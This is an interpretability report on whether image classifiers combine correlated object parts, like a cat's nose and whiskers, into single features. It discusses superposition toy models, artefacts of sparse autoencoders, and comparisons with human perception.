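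The selected fragments also classified better. On new images, they detected 95.6% of faces with no false alarms. Fragments covering 4% of the face detected 97%, but with 30.4% false alarms. Fragments covering 33% had no false alarms but detected only 39% of faces.

The search could choose any rectangle as a fragment, regardless of the boundaries between named parts. Ullman and colleagues didn't compare the fragments with a list of parts, but they describe one group as covering the "hairline region", which includes some hair and some forehead. This suggests that composites can be useful for more than saving units, because a patch of nose with whiskers can be more informative about the label than either part alone, as in the AND row of the cat example.

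Composites can coexist with detectors for smaller pieces, though. Ullman and colleagues also represented fragments as arrangements of simpler ones, and Ullman and Epshtein found in *Visual Classification by a Hierarchy of Extended Fragments* that hierarchical features were more informative than similar non-hierarchical ones. A network could likewise have whisker detectors in one layer and a nose-and-whiskers unit in the next.

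Training may not find the most informative fragments. Ullman and colleagues searched for theirs directly, whereas gradient descent moves in small steps and may settle on something less informative. When they replaced a network's learned first-layer features with the selected fragments, its classification improved markedly. That network dates from 2002, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about current ones.

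### Separate detectors as a safeguard

The case for merging is weaker when one part is hidden or its detector is unreliable. Whiskers are thin and disappear in a blurred photograph, while the nose usually stays visible. A later layer can give a separate whisker unit less weight when the photograph is blurred, but it can't do this if a single unit has already summed the whiskers and nose.

Similarly, suppose another unit detects the collar, so the network can learn to accept a cat without visible whiskers. With a separate nose unit, the network can require a nose, which falsely accepts the 20% of cat-free photographs that contain something nose-like. With only the sum, it must accept any output of at least 1, which by the earlier numbers falsely accepts 36%, because whisker-like lines alone are now enough. Separate units help only if the training images included collars. Otherwise, the network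 would have learned to treat a nose without whiskers as weak evidence, however it stored the two parts.

The classifier that Ullman and colleagues built has this kind of redundancy. Its fragments overlap and come in several sizes, which would be wasteful for reconstructing the images. The classifier takes the best match from each region of the face, adds up the evidence and compares the total with a threshold, so a single face-like patch in a landscape is very unlikely to cause a false alarm. A face missing one region still provides evidence from the others. The overlap also makes the classifier sensitive to how the parts are arranged, because cutting up a face and moving the pieces destroys the fragments that crossed the cuts.

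Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, describe a more surprising form of redundancy in DINOv2. For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important features activates on the object, and another activates everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is present. They suggest that spreading the evidence over the object and its surroundings keeps the model stable when something covers the object. This benefit is plausible, but the features may exist for another reason, such as marking the object's outline.

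### Superposition, and when pairs collapse

Merging isn't the only way to fit more into a layer. In superposition, each feature instead keeps its own direction, but the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input *x* is a list of feature values. A value is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a shorter one, *h*, and tries to restore it:

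*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, *b* is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on features the researchers designate as important.

Two features can share a single number if they point in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. The model reads the first feature from *h* and the second from −*h*, and the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. This works unless both features are present, so it suits features that rarely occur together. If each feature independently appears in 5% of images, both appear in only 0.25%. Opposite directions would be useless for a cat's nose and whiskers, because a face that shows both gives 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a photograph without a cat. Merging is better for features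 like these, which nearly always occur together.

The trained models largely followed this logic. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposing directions. Features that always occurred together, such as fur, ears and eyes in Elhage and colleagues' idealised example, ended up at right angles if there was room. With less room, they moved as close together as possible. When there was too little room for both members of a pair *a* and *b*, the model dropped their difference, (*a* − *b*)/√2, and kept only their main shared direction, (*a* + *b*)/√2, which is the nose-and-whiskers sum apart from the scaling.

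Elhage and colleagues showed the collapse with six features in two dimensions. The features came in three pairs. Both features in a pair were always present or absent together, but their values when present were independent. When the features were rare, their directions formed a hexagon, with the two directions in each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, the directions in each pair moved closer together until the model's solution matched that of PCA.

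As features become more common, those from different pairs are often present at once, so the ReLU can no longer filter out most of the interference between them. Stronger correlation can't explain the collapse, because the correlation between partners fell as it happened. Based on how the researchers generated the data, that correlation is about 0.75 when the features are very rare and 0.6 when they appear in half of the inputs.

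These experiments suggest that a network with plenty of capacity does not tend to merge correlated features. In a larger toy model with two groups of correlated features, the directions within each group were nearly at right angles, even though the model used superposition overall.

Importance and frequency also affect which features share space. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, in which features are independent. Important features get a dimension each, unimportant ones get none, and those in between can share if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. If a feature represents only whether a part is visible, its kurtosis is above 3 only when the part appears in fewer than about 21%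 or more than about 79% of photographs. A part visible in half of the photographs has a kurtosis of 1, so in this model it gets a whole dimension or none.

Dravid and colleagues assume instead that making a feature cleaner brings smaller and smaller gains. In their model, the best allocation isolates the most important features well and the rest only partly.

A unit may also mix features when doing so saves no capacity. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many units as features, where random starting weights can push several features towards the same unit and some kinds of regularisation or noise then keep them there. A mixed unit therefore doesn't prove that the network had too few units.

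### When interference helps

In the standard account, overlap between features is noise that the network has to remove. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that it can also help. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i* and *f<sub>i</sub>* its value, the toy model restores the feature as

*f<sub>i</sub>*′ = ReLU(‖*w<sub>i</sub>*‖² *f<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*w<sub>i</sub>* · *w<sub>j</sub>*) *f<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*)

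The sum in the middle is the interference from the other features. If a nose and whiskers share one direction with a weight of 1/√2 each, the model reconstructs the nose as half the nose value plus half the whisker value. When both parts are visible with a value of 1, interference from the whiskers adds the missing half, so the nose is reconstructed at 1. When only the nose is visible, the model reconstructs both parts at 0.5.

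The shared direction also has smaller weights. Its squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for separate directions. Most training procedures include some weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the shared direction even if there is room for two.

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on text, treating words as features. They removed words such as prepositions, recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent remaining words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained toy models to compress and restore these lists. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features, the features' directions followed the correlations with fewer than six dimensions, formed opposite pairs with six to ten, and were at right angles to each other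 with twelve.

The word "Beatles" shows how far a model can rely on context. The model barely restored the word when given it alone. It did much better with real passages because the band members' surnames helped, and context improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained the word. A negative bias limited false alarms in passages with similar words but no "Beatles". Similarly, a concept model may infer a bird's tail colour from its head, but careless labelling makes that inference worthwhile, whereas here the reason is a shortage of space.

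In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish *incidental* sharing of dimensions, between features that rarely occur together, from *structural* sharing, between related features such as the days of the week. They prove that in the toy model, once the available dimensions are full, each feature settles into one group, whose members share a set of dimensions and don't interfere with other groups. Separating features recovers independent ones when the sharing is incidental, but when the features are related it can discard information about how they relate, which for a nose and whiskers could include their usual arrangement on the face.

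### From toy models to trained networks

The toy models start from a known list of features and have to reconstruct every one of them. A trained classifier has no such list, and its loss may not require it to reconstruct a nose. The experiments therefore can't show whether a particular classifier merges nose and whiskers, or how wide it would have to be to separate them. Shi and colleagues stress that even among toy models, the arrangement depends on the loss and the distribution of the features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

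Some evidence from a real classifier is consistent with superposition. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) clustered the activations of an early ResNet-50 layer to find directions in it. They scored each direction by the similarity between the five images that activated it most, and the clustered directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units. This doesn't establish that the layer holds more than 256 features because, as Shi and colleagues point out, features at right angles to each other also produce mixed units if their directions don't line up with the units.

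*Into the Rabbit Hull* tests the role of co-occurrence more directly, in DINOv2. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features, to extract 32,000 features. They compared how often two features were active together with how closely their directions aligned. The correlation was only 0.28, so co-occurrence accounted for about 8% of the variation in alignment. The paper also reports pairs of features with nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, much as the toy models would predict for features that exclude each other.

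The weak correlation doesn't refute the toy models, which put correlated features at right angles when there are enough dimensions and side by side when there aren't. A large network may do both for different features, which an average over all pairs would hide. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so a classifier might arrange the same features differently. The measurement also depends on the sparse autoencoder, which can merge or split features that occur together.

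## Splitting activations into sparse features: do the parts come apart?

A single unit often mixes several features because of superposition. Researchers hope that a sparse autoencoder, such as the one that produced the 32,000 DINOv2 features, can separate them so that each entry in its learned list represents one feature.

### How the list is learned

The network under study stays fixed. Researchers run many images through it and record the activations *a* of one layer. A small second network then turns *a* into one number per entry and turns these numbers back into activations:

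*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*a*′ = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one entry, and *f* records how strongly each entry is active. Training lowers

loss = ‖*a* − *a*′‖² + *λ* Σ*f<sub>i</sub>*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry, which keeps most entries at zero. Some versions drop this penalty and instead keep only the *k* largest values. Either way, the loss does not depend on labels, parts, or how later layers use *a*.

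Splitting activations into sparse features can separate what one unit mixes. Suppose a layer has two units, and cat faces produce the activations (1, 1) while car fronts produce (1, 0), so the first unit responds to both. With one entry along each of these directions, every image needs only one active entry, and cats and cars activate different entries. This works because cat faces and car fronts rarely appear together.

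### Why parts that appear together may share an entry

In the earlier calculation, the nose and whiskers were each visible in half of the photographs, and in 95% of the photographs they were either both visible or both hidden. Suppose the network stores them separately, in two perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a value of 1 when its part is visible.

With one entry for each part, a face that shows both parts incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. A single entry halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same face with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41*λ*, but it leaves a squared error of 0.5 on the 5% of photographs that show only one part. If each value is chosen to minimize the loss, the merged list has the lower loss once *λ* exceeds about 0.09. The autoencoder would then learn a combined nose-and-whiskers feature that the network doesn't have.

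A longer list can have it both ways:

| Entries in the list | Active for nose alone | Active for whiskers alone | Active for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose; whiskers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nose; whiskers; nose with whiskers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both lists reconstruct every photograph perfectly. The extra entry lowers the average number of active entries from 1 to 0.525, so a limit on active entries favours the list with the extra entry, even though that entry adds no information.

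Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such entries compositions. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two entries from a list of six (one for each colour and each shape), but only one from a list of nine (one for each combination). Compositions can form even when colour and shape are completely independent.

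To look for compositions in a real model, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first one's entries. The first had 49,152 entries for the language model GPT-2 Small, and the second had to rebuild each entry's direction from a list of 2,304 directions. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's pieces, another language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

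The pieces account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, though. Breaking a direction into familiar pieces also doesn't prove that the network builds it from them. A network could have a real Einstein feature whose direction lies near those of "scientist" and "German" because the meanings are related.

### Entries with holes, and entries that divide

*Absorption*, which occurs when one feature implies another, can produce a composite without any extra entry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One entry seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". An entry for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction.

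They then checked that this affected the model's output. Removing the "short" entry sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect when they first took the "starts with S" component out of the entry's direction, so the entry had been carrying the information about the first letter.

Suppose that visible whiskers always appear with a nose, but many noses appear without visible whiskers. For a cat's face with whiskers, the separate list needs two active entries. An absorbing list needs only one, because its whisker entry also contains the nose direction and its nose entry stays off. A researcher would find one entry for "nose with whiskers" and another for noses without them, and might conclude that the network represents a cat's nose and a dog's nose as different features, even though it may have stored nose and whiskers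 separately.

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common with longer lists and fewer active entries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the general entry is completely off and a single other entry has replaced it.

Longer lists also cause *splitting*, in which one entry becomes several narrower ones. In the same study, one autoencoder had one entry for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with an upper-case "L". For images, whiskers might split into whiskers on dark fur and whiskers on pale fur. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as a problem in itself, since the narrower entries together still cover the concept. But splitting makes the number of entries for a cat's face depend partly on the list length the researcher chose,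 so that number can't be used to count the parts the network distinguishes.

### What happens when the list is too short

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the opposite case, an autoencoder with fewer entries than there are features, in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an autoencoder with a single entry on artificial activations built from two features at right angles. When the features were independent, the entry matched the first feature. When the second feature appeared only together with the first, in 20% of cases, the entry also took on a share of the second, about a quarter as large as its share of the first. They call this mixing *hedging*.

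The size of the share follows from minimizing the squared reconstruction error. In these data, the direction with the smallest error contains 0.24 of the second feature for every 1 of the first. For nose and whiskers, at the frequencies used above, the same calculation gives equal shares. The same arithmetic makes a small network collapse two correlated features into one direction, so the merged entry looks the same whether the network was too small or the list was too short.

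Hedging also happens when two features tend not to occur together. The entry for one feature then includes a negative component of the other, so an entry for cat noses might include a small negative component for dog ears. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't reduce hedging in this case or when one feature implied the other, but it did when the features were only mildly correlated.

When the autoencoder had two entries for the two correlated features, it recovered both correctly. This is encouraging, but the correlation was weak. The second feature appeared in 20% of the examples that contained the first and in 10% of the others. For the cat's nose and whiskers in the example above, the corresponding figures are 95% and 5%, which favor a merged entry much more strongly.

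To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 entries to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked whether the old entries lost parts of their directions to the new ones. Hedging was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 entries or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one test, a new entry for style sheets in web pages took part of its direction from an older entry for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets.

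Lengthening the list therefore reduces hedging and increases absorption. A *matryoshka* autoencoder reduces absorption by requiring the first few entries to also reconstruct the activations by themselves, but hedging increases because these entries then behave like a short list. Giving these inner lists less weight improved several measures of quality, though the researchers don't expect it to remove both problems.

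The three studies used language models and artificial data. The artificial features are random directions with nothing specific to text, so the same pressures should exist in a vision model. Finding out how often they produce a false composite there requires separate measurements.

### What the lists contain in vision models

Much work on vision uses a related method called CRAFT, which has no sparsity charge. It collects the activations of a layer in a table *A*, with one row per image, and approximates it as

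*A* ≈ *ZD*<sup>T</sup>

The columns of *D* are the learned directions, and *Z* records how much of each direction every image contains. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers. The researcher chooses the number of directions in advance.

Banning negative numbers tends to make the result sparse, but it doesn't always determine the directions. Suppose one unit responds to noses and another to whiskers, and in every image neither response is more than twice the other. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then reconstruct the data exactly, but so do (2, 1) and (1, 2). For example, (3, 3) is three times (1, 0) plus three times (0, 1), but it is also (2, 1) plus (1, 2). Only images in which one part is missing or very faint rule out the mixed directions.

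In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find CRAFT's directions easier to understand than single units. They chose 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used CRAFT to find ten directions in the layer's activations, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

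Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two more images belonged with the first nine. Across three experiments with 560 participants and 15,720 responses, the directions were significantly easier to interpret than the units, especially in the deepest layers.

This is good evidence that learned directions mix fewer unrelated patterns, but much weaker evidence that they separate parts. If a direction responds to a nose with whiskers, nine such pictures are as easy to match with a tenth as nine pictures of whiskers alone.

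Colin and colleagues also found that the network relies more on the directions than on single units. They removed the unit or direction that an image activated most and measured how far the class score fell. But a CRAFT direction can span many units, and ten such directions have to account for most of the layer's activity on the chosen images, so removing one may take out more activity than removing one unit. Comparing removals of equal size would show whether this explains the result.

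The closest thing to a list of a cat's parts is in Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), *VITAL*, a paper on generating pictures of what a network responds to. It shows the top five concepts that CRAFT identified in a ResNet-50 for four animals:

| Class | Names of the top five concepts |
|---|---|
| Tabby cat | Cat face, fur with stripes, cat whisker, brown fur, white fur |
| Rabbit | Rabbit face, rabbit ear, rabbit fur, grass, surface |
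| Bear | Bear ear, bear face, bear leg, water, spiky fur |
| German shepherd | Dog face, dog ear, dog leg, dog body, grass |

The names are too uncertain for a whisker entry separate from the face to count as direct evidence against a nose-and-whiskers composite. CRAFT supplied the directions and the images that activate them, but not the names, and the paper doesn't specify who chose those. For single units elsewhere in the paper, Görgün and colleagues labelled the likely meaning themselves.

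Even if the names are accurate, the "cat face" direction may also respond to whiskers, and the "cat whisker" direction may respond to the whole muzzle. Hiding the whiskers and measuring both directions would test this. The lists do suggest that the network has no single indivisible pattern for an animal's head, because ears or whiskers appear as separate entries in all four. None of the lists has a separate entry for the nose or the eyes, but each list has only five places, so these could have ranked lower.

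The DINOv2 list includes stranger entries, such as those that *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes as active everywhere except on an object in the picture. The researchers treat these as features of the model, and they may be right, but absorption would create the same pattern. Suppose every patch of an image stores "there is a rabbit in this picture", and the patches on the rabbit also store "this is the rabbit". The second feature implies the first, so absorption would produce one entry that contains both directions and is active on the rabbit, and another for "there is a rabbit in this picture" that is active everywhere else. If this happened, the rabbit entry's direction should contain some of the other entry's direction, as "short" contained some of "starts with S".

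*ConceptScope*, which separates the effect of a turtle's shell from that of the beach, also obtains its concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Its conclusions therefore depend on the autoencoder representing shell and beach with different features. If they shared one, hiding that feature would hide both, and the effect measured for the turtle would include part of the effect of its surroundings.

### Do the entries match human concepts one to one?

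Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a stricter standard for what counts as a basic component. A list of directions must reconstruct the activations well, and its directions must be distinct enough that no activation has two different sparse descriptions. If at most *K* directions are active at once, the second condition holds when the overlap between any two directions, measured with an inner product fitted to the list, is below

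1 / (2*K* − 1)

The overlap must stay below 0.2 with three active directions and below about 0.01 with 50. They call directions that meet this standard *atoms*, and they define a stability score as the share of the list's behaviour that satisfies the condition. An autoencoder with learned activation thresholds for its entries scored above 98 out of 100 in all eight combinations of model and dataset they tested. Six of these used language models and two used image generators, so none tested an image classifier.

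Lists with higher stability also tended to have entries with clearer meanings (rank correlation 0.71). But the condition doesn't detect composites. If a list has a direction for nose and whiskers together but none for either alone, that direction may overlap little with the other directions and could easily meet the condition. The condition also guarantees a unique description only within one list, and a different list may describe the same activations just as well.

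Hu and colleagues then compared atoms with human concepts in three language models. They used HowNet, a database in which experts describe words through basic units of meaning. For each unit, they searched for the atom that was active on most of the words described with that unit and few others, and then for the best combination of atoms. Only about 1% of the units matched a single atom. Most needed more than six atoms, drawn from different layers.

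Some of this mismatch is expected. A search that can combine atoms will match a human unit at least as well as the best single atom does, and human units that cover more words needed more atoms. Splitting would also spread one concept over many atoms. Some of the mismatches seem to come from gaps in HowNet, since manual checks found words that fit a unit of meaning but that the experts hadn't listed under it.

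These atoms are mostly finer than the human units, whereas a feature combining nose and whiskers would be coarser than the human parts. A network could show both kinds of mismatch, but the HowNet result is no reason to expect coarser features in a vision classifier.

### Separating the network's groupings from the tool's

The simplest check is to train several autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer. A nose-and-whiskers entry that appears only in short lists probably results from hedging, while one that appears only in long lists is more likely a composition or the result of absorption. Leask and colleagues compared sizes by moving entries from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller list lacked, while one that worsened it carried information the smaller list already had. Of the 1,536 entries in one list,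 657 had no close counterpart in a list of 768, so the network may still represent a part that is absent from a short list.

An entry that appears at every dictionary size is more likely to be a real feature of the network. But it could still combine two parts that nearly always appear together, because merging them may lower the training loss at any size.

Researchers should also repeat the training with different random starting values, because "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features" (the title of a 2025 paper cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). If the composite appears in only one run out of five, there is little reason to attribute it to the network. Agreement between runs rules out an accident of the starting values, but not a bias in the loss, which is the same in every run.

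*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also raises the question of whether these tools beat random baselines. For composites, a useful baseline would be an untrained network of the same design. Noses appear next to whiskers in photographs, so even random filters will respond to the two together. If an autoencoder also finds a nose-and-whiskers entry in the untrained network, training the classifier didn't create the grouping.

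Changing the images is more informative than changing the seed. Suppose we add photographs that show only one of the two parts until nose and whiskers agree in 60% of cases instead of 95%. In this section's opening example, the merged list then has the lower loss only if *λ* exceeds about 0.9, ten times the earlier value. If the entry now splits into nose and whiskers, the grouping came from the tool and its images, because the network hasn't changed. But if the network itself adds the two parts into a single direction, a nose alone and whiskers alone both activate that direction, and no choice of images will split it.

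The last step is to intervene in the network. A researcher can use photographs that show one part without the other to find a direction for the nose and another for the whiskers, without an autoencoder. The researcher then removes the nose direction from the activations. If this lowers the "cat" score for a photograph showing only the nose and leaves the score unchanged for one showing only whiskers, the network stores the two parts separately at this layer, and a merged entry in the autoencoder's dictionary is an artefact.

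Later layers could still combine features that this layer separates, such as noses and whiskers. If replacing the signal from a visible nose with an equally strong whisker signal never changes the output, the two are interchangeable to the rest of the network.

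## Human observers and primate neurons as comparisons

A network may use a feature that matches no labelled part, yet people may still recognise what it responds to. People notice many patterns they have no word for, so a list of named parts covers only a small part of what they see. Researchers have therefore also compared network features with what people can recognise, with how they judge similarity, and with neurons in monkeys and people.

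### Can people tell what a feature responds to?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are general starting points for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model and chose those that mattered most for classifying 559 varied photographs. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

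For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activate it strongly, heatmaps of where it responds in them, and a synthetic image that maximises its activation. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

To score a click, the researchers ranked the pixels of the new photograph's heatmap. If *p* is the percentile of the clicked pixel and *p<sub>μ</sub>* is the percentile of the heatmap's average value, a click above the average scores

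0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p<sub>μ</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>μ</sub>*)

Below the average, the score falls linearly to 0. If the average lies at the 71st percentile, a click at the 92nd scores about 0.86 and a click at the 83rd about 0.71. These were the median scores for ViT-B and DINOv2, respectively. The table gives them as percentages and also shows how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

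| Model | Localizability (clicks) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. But DINOv3 and CLIP came within a point of ViT-S on the clicking task, so training type alone doesn't explain the gap. The test may also favour the supervised models, because they learned from labels that are mostly everyday names and the researchers picked the photographs by ImageNet class.

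Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately and described least consistently. In many studies, a researcher names a feature after looking at a few images that strongly activate it, so the researcher's confidence in that name may be weak evidence that it is correct.

Older experiments, including the one that found CRAFT's directions easier to understand than single units, used an easier task. Participants saw images that activated a unit or direction strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones. In a control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which carried almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been right half the time,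 but they were right 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could work out what the unit did not respond to. If such elimination is easier for CRAFT's directions than for units, part of the directions' measured advantage is an artefact of the task.

Across six models, none of three benchmarks (classifying images, segmenting them, and grouping patches of the same object) correlated significantly with how well people understood a model's features. The researchers conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but I don't think six models can establish this. With so few, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.81 in size to be significant. The correlation between segmentation and how well descriptions fitted the images was −0.77, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

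The best predictor was how focal the features are. To measure this, the researchers took the sparsity formula that *Linking in Style* applied to changes in nine labels and used it on the pixels of a heatmap. The result correlated at 0.91 with localizability and at 0.99 with the fit of the descriptions. That makes sense, because people can point to a feature that responds to one small region, but have to guess what several regions share when the feature is diffuse. DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's.

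A focal feature can still combine parts. If a feature responds to a cat's nose and whiskers together, a click on either lands on the hot region of the heatmap. The descriptions wouldn't reveal the combination either, because the researchers scored them against crops 96 pixels wide, which would usually contain both parts in a portrait of a cat. A high score therefore means that people can understand the feature, but they may understand it as a combination of parts, such as a muzzle.

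### Which object is the odd one out?

Another predictor of whether people could locate a model's features was whether the model groups very different objects as people do. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short report by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the clicking experiment, compared six models with people on choosing the odd one out of three objects. The models matched people's choices between 40.8% and 50.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Those that matched more often tended to have features that people could locate.

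Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used odd-one-out questions about sets of three images to find out which properties people and networks rely on. The human data were 4.7 million answers about photographs of 1,854 objects. To calculate VGG-16's answers, they scored each pair of images in a set by multiplying the two images' activations unit by unit and adding up the products. They counted the image outside the highest-scoring pair as the odd one out.

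They then fitted a short list of numbers to each object to predict the answers. Each position in the list is a *dimension*, such as "food-related" or "round". The numbers couldn't be negative and most had to be close to zero, much as in a sparse autoencoder. The human answers gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70.

Two raters sorted the dimensions into semantic, visual, mixed and unclear without knowing which came from people. The human dimensions were mostly semantic. VGG-16 had a much larger share of visual dimensions and of mixed ones, such as "green and organic". Four other networks also had a visual bias, although CLIP's was weaker.

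Even dimensions that seemed to match differed. Both lists had a dimension for animals. Animals consistently scored high on the human one, but the network's gave some animals very low values and gave high values to cages, mesh and various natural objects. Many training photographs may show animals behind bars, which would make this another case of features linked by co-occurrence. Another possible explanation is that fur and mesh share a texture.

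Heatmaps and generated images had mostly supported the names that people gave the network's dimensions. The differences appeared only when Mahner and colleagues looked for images that scored high on one list and low on the other. Names based on strong examples can therefore mislead, because the highest-scoring animal pictures don't show which animals the dimension misses.

People and VGG-16 often chose the same odd one out using different dimensions, just as two classifiers can both label a cat correctly when one uses its whiskers and the other its fur. Agreement on the answer is therefore weak evidence that they share features.

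The comparison is somewhat uneven because a person who sees a hammer, a saw and a banana can draw on what they know about tools, while VGG-16 has only what it learned from classifying photographs. The researchers acknowledge that people may also recognise objects by visual features, and use their knowledge of meaning only when they judge similarity. If so, the human dimensions describe how people think about objects more than how they see them.

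### Images that only the network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, gave people and networks the same object recognition task. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a photograph, such as one of a bear. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. Later layers receive only these activations, so the network gives both images the same label.

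The result is called a *model metamer*, after colours that look identical to people although they consist of different wavelengths. If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should still see a bear. The experiments covered ten vision networks, and participants chose one of 16 categories for each image. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance (about 6%) for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise.

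Merging parts also creates metamers. If a network keeps only the sum of its nose and whisker signals, an image with only a cat's nose and one with only its whiskers can produce the same response. A person would notice the difference but would probably call both animals cats. The metamers in the experiment are more worrying because people couldn't name their category.

The networks don't seem to share these blind spots. According to MIT News' *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, a second network was as poor as people at recognising the first one's metamers. So at least part of the mismatch comes from the particular network rather than from a way of seeing common to all machines. Training networks on adversarially altered images made the metamers easier for people to recognise, although not as easy as the original photographs. MIT News quotes Feather as saying the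 reason is unknown.

The search for metamers starts from noise and finds images that no camera would produce. Metamers show which differences a network discards, but a network could discard all of them and still classify ordinary photographs well. The search needs the activations at every step, so we can't run it on a person. There may be images that we recognize as a bear but a network would process as noise.

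### People learn combined features as well

So far, this report has compared the classifiers' features with the names and judgements people give. If human vision also relies on features that combine several parts, a unit that responds to a nose and whiskers together is less strange than it looks.

In Schyns and Rodet's *Categorization creates functional features* (1997), participants learned to sort unfamiliar computer-drawn objects called "Martian cells". The order in which they learned the categories changed which features they used to represent identical cells and how the cells looked to them. A simulation that could create features explained the results better than one with a fixed set of features. At least in this task, the parts people saw depended on which distinctions they had learned to make, much as a network's features depend on its labels.

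Goldstone (2000), in *Unitization during Category Learning*, tested whether people can learn to perceive several parts as a single unit. Some participants could categorise an object from one component, while others had to check a combination of five. Practice made the five-component task much easier. It didn't bring the same improvement when one component was enough, or when the five components couldn't form a unit. The effect of practice also depended on the order of the components, how close together they were and whether they touched. A cat's nose and whiskers sit side by side in the same arrangement on every cat, so they seem to be good candidates for becoming a unit.

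People could answer faster either because they merged the components or because they became quicker at checking each one. To distinguish these explanations, Goldstone compared response times with models in which people perceive the components independently and then combine the evidence. For example, suppose a person checks all five components at once, and each check finishes within half a second on 80% of trials. If the checks are independent, all five finish in time on only 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, of trials. After long practice, participants responded faster than was possible under his models of independent perception.

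This inference assumes that the times the five checks take are independent. If people are alert on some trials and tired on others, the checks speed up and slow down together, and all five could finish in time on far more than 33% of trials without any merging. But changes in alertness wouldn't explain why the improvement disappeared when the components couldn't form a unit, so I find the merging account more convincing.

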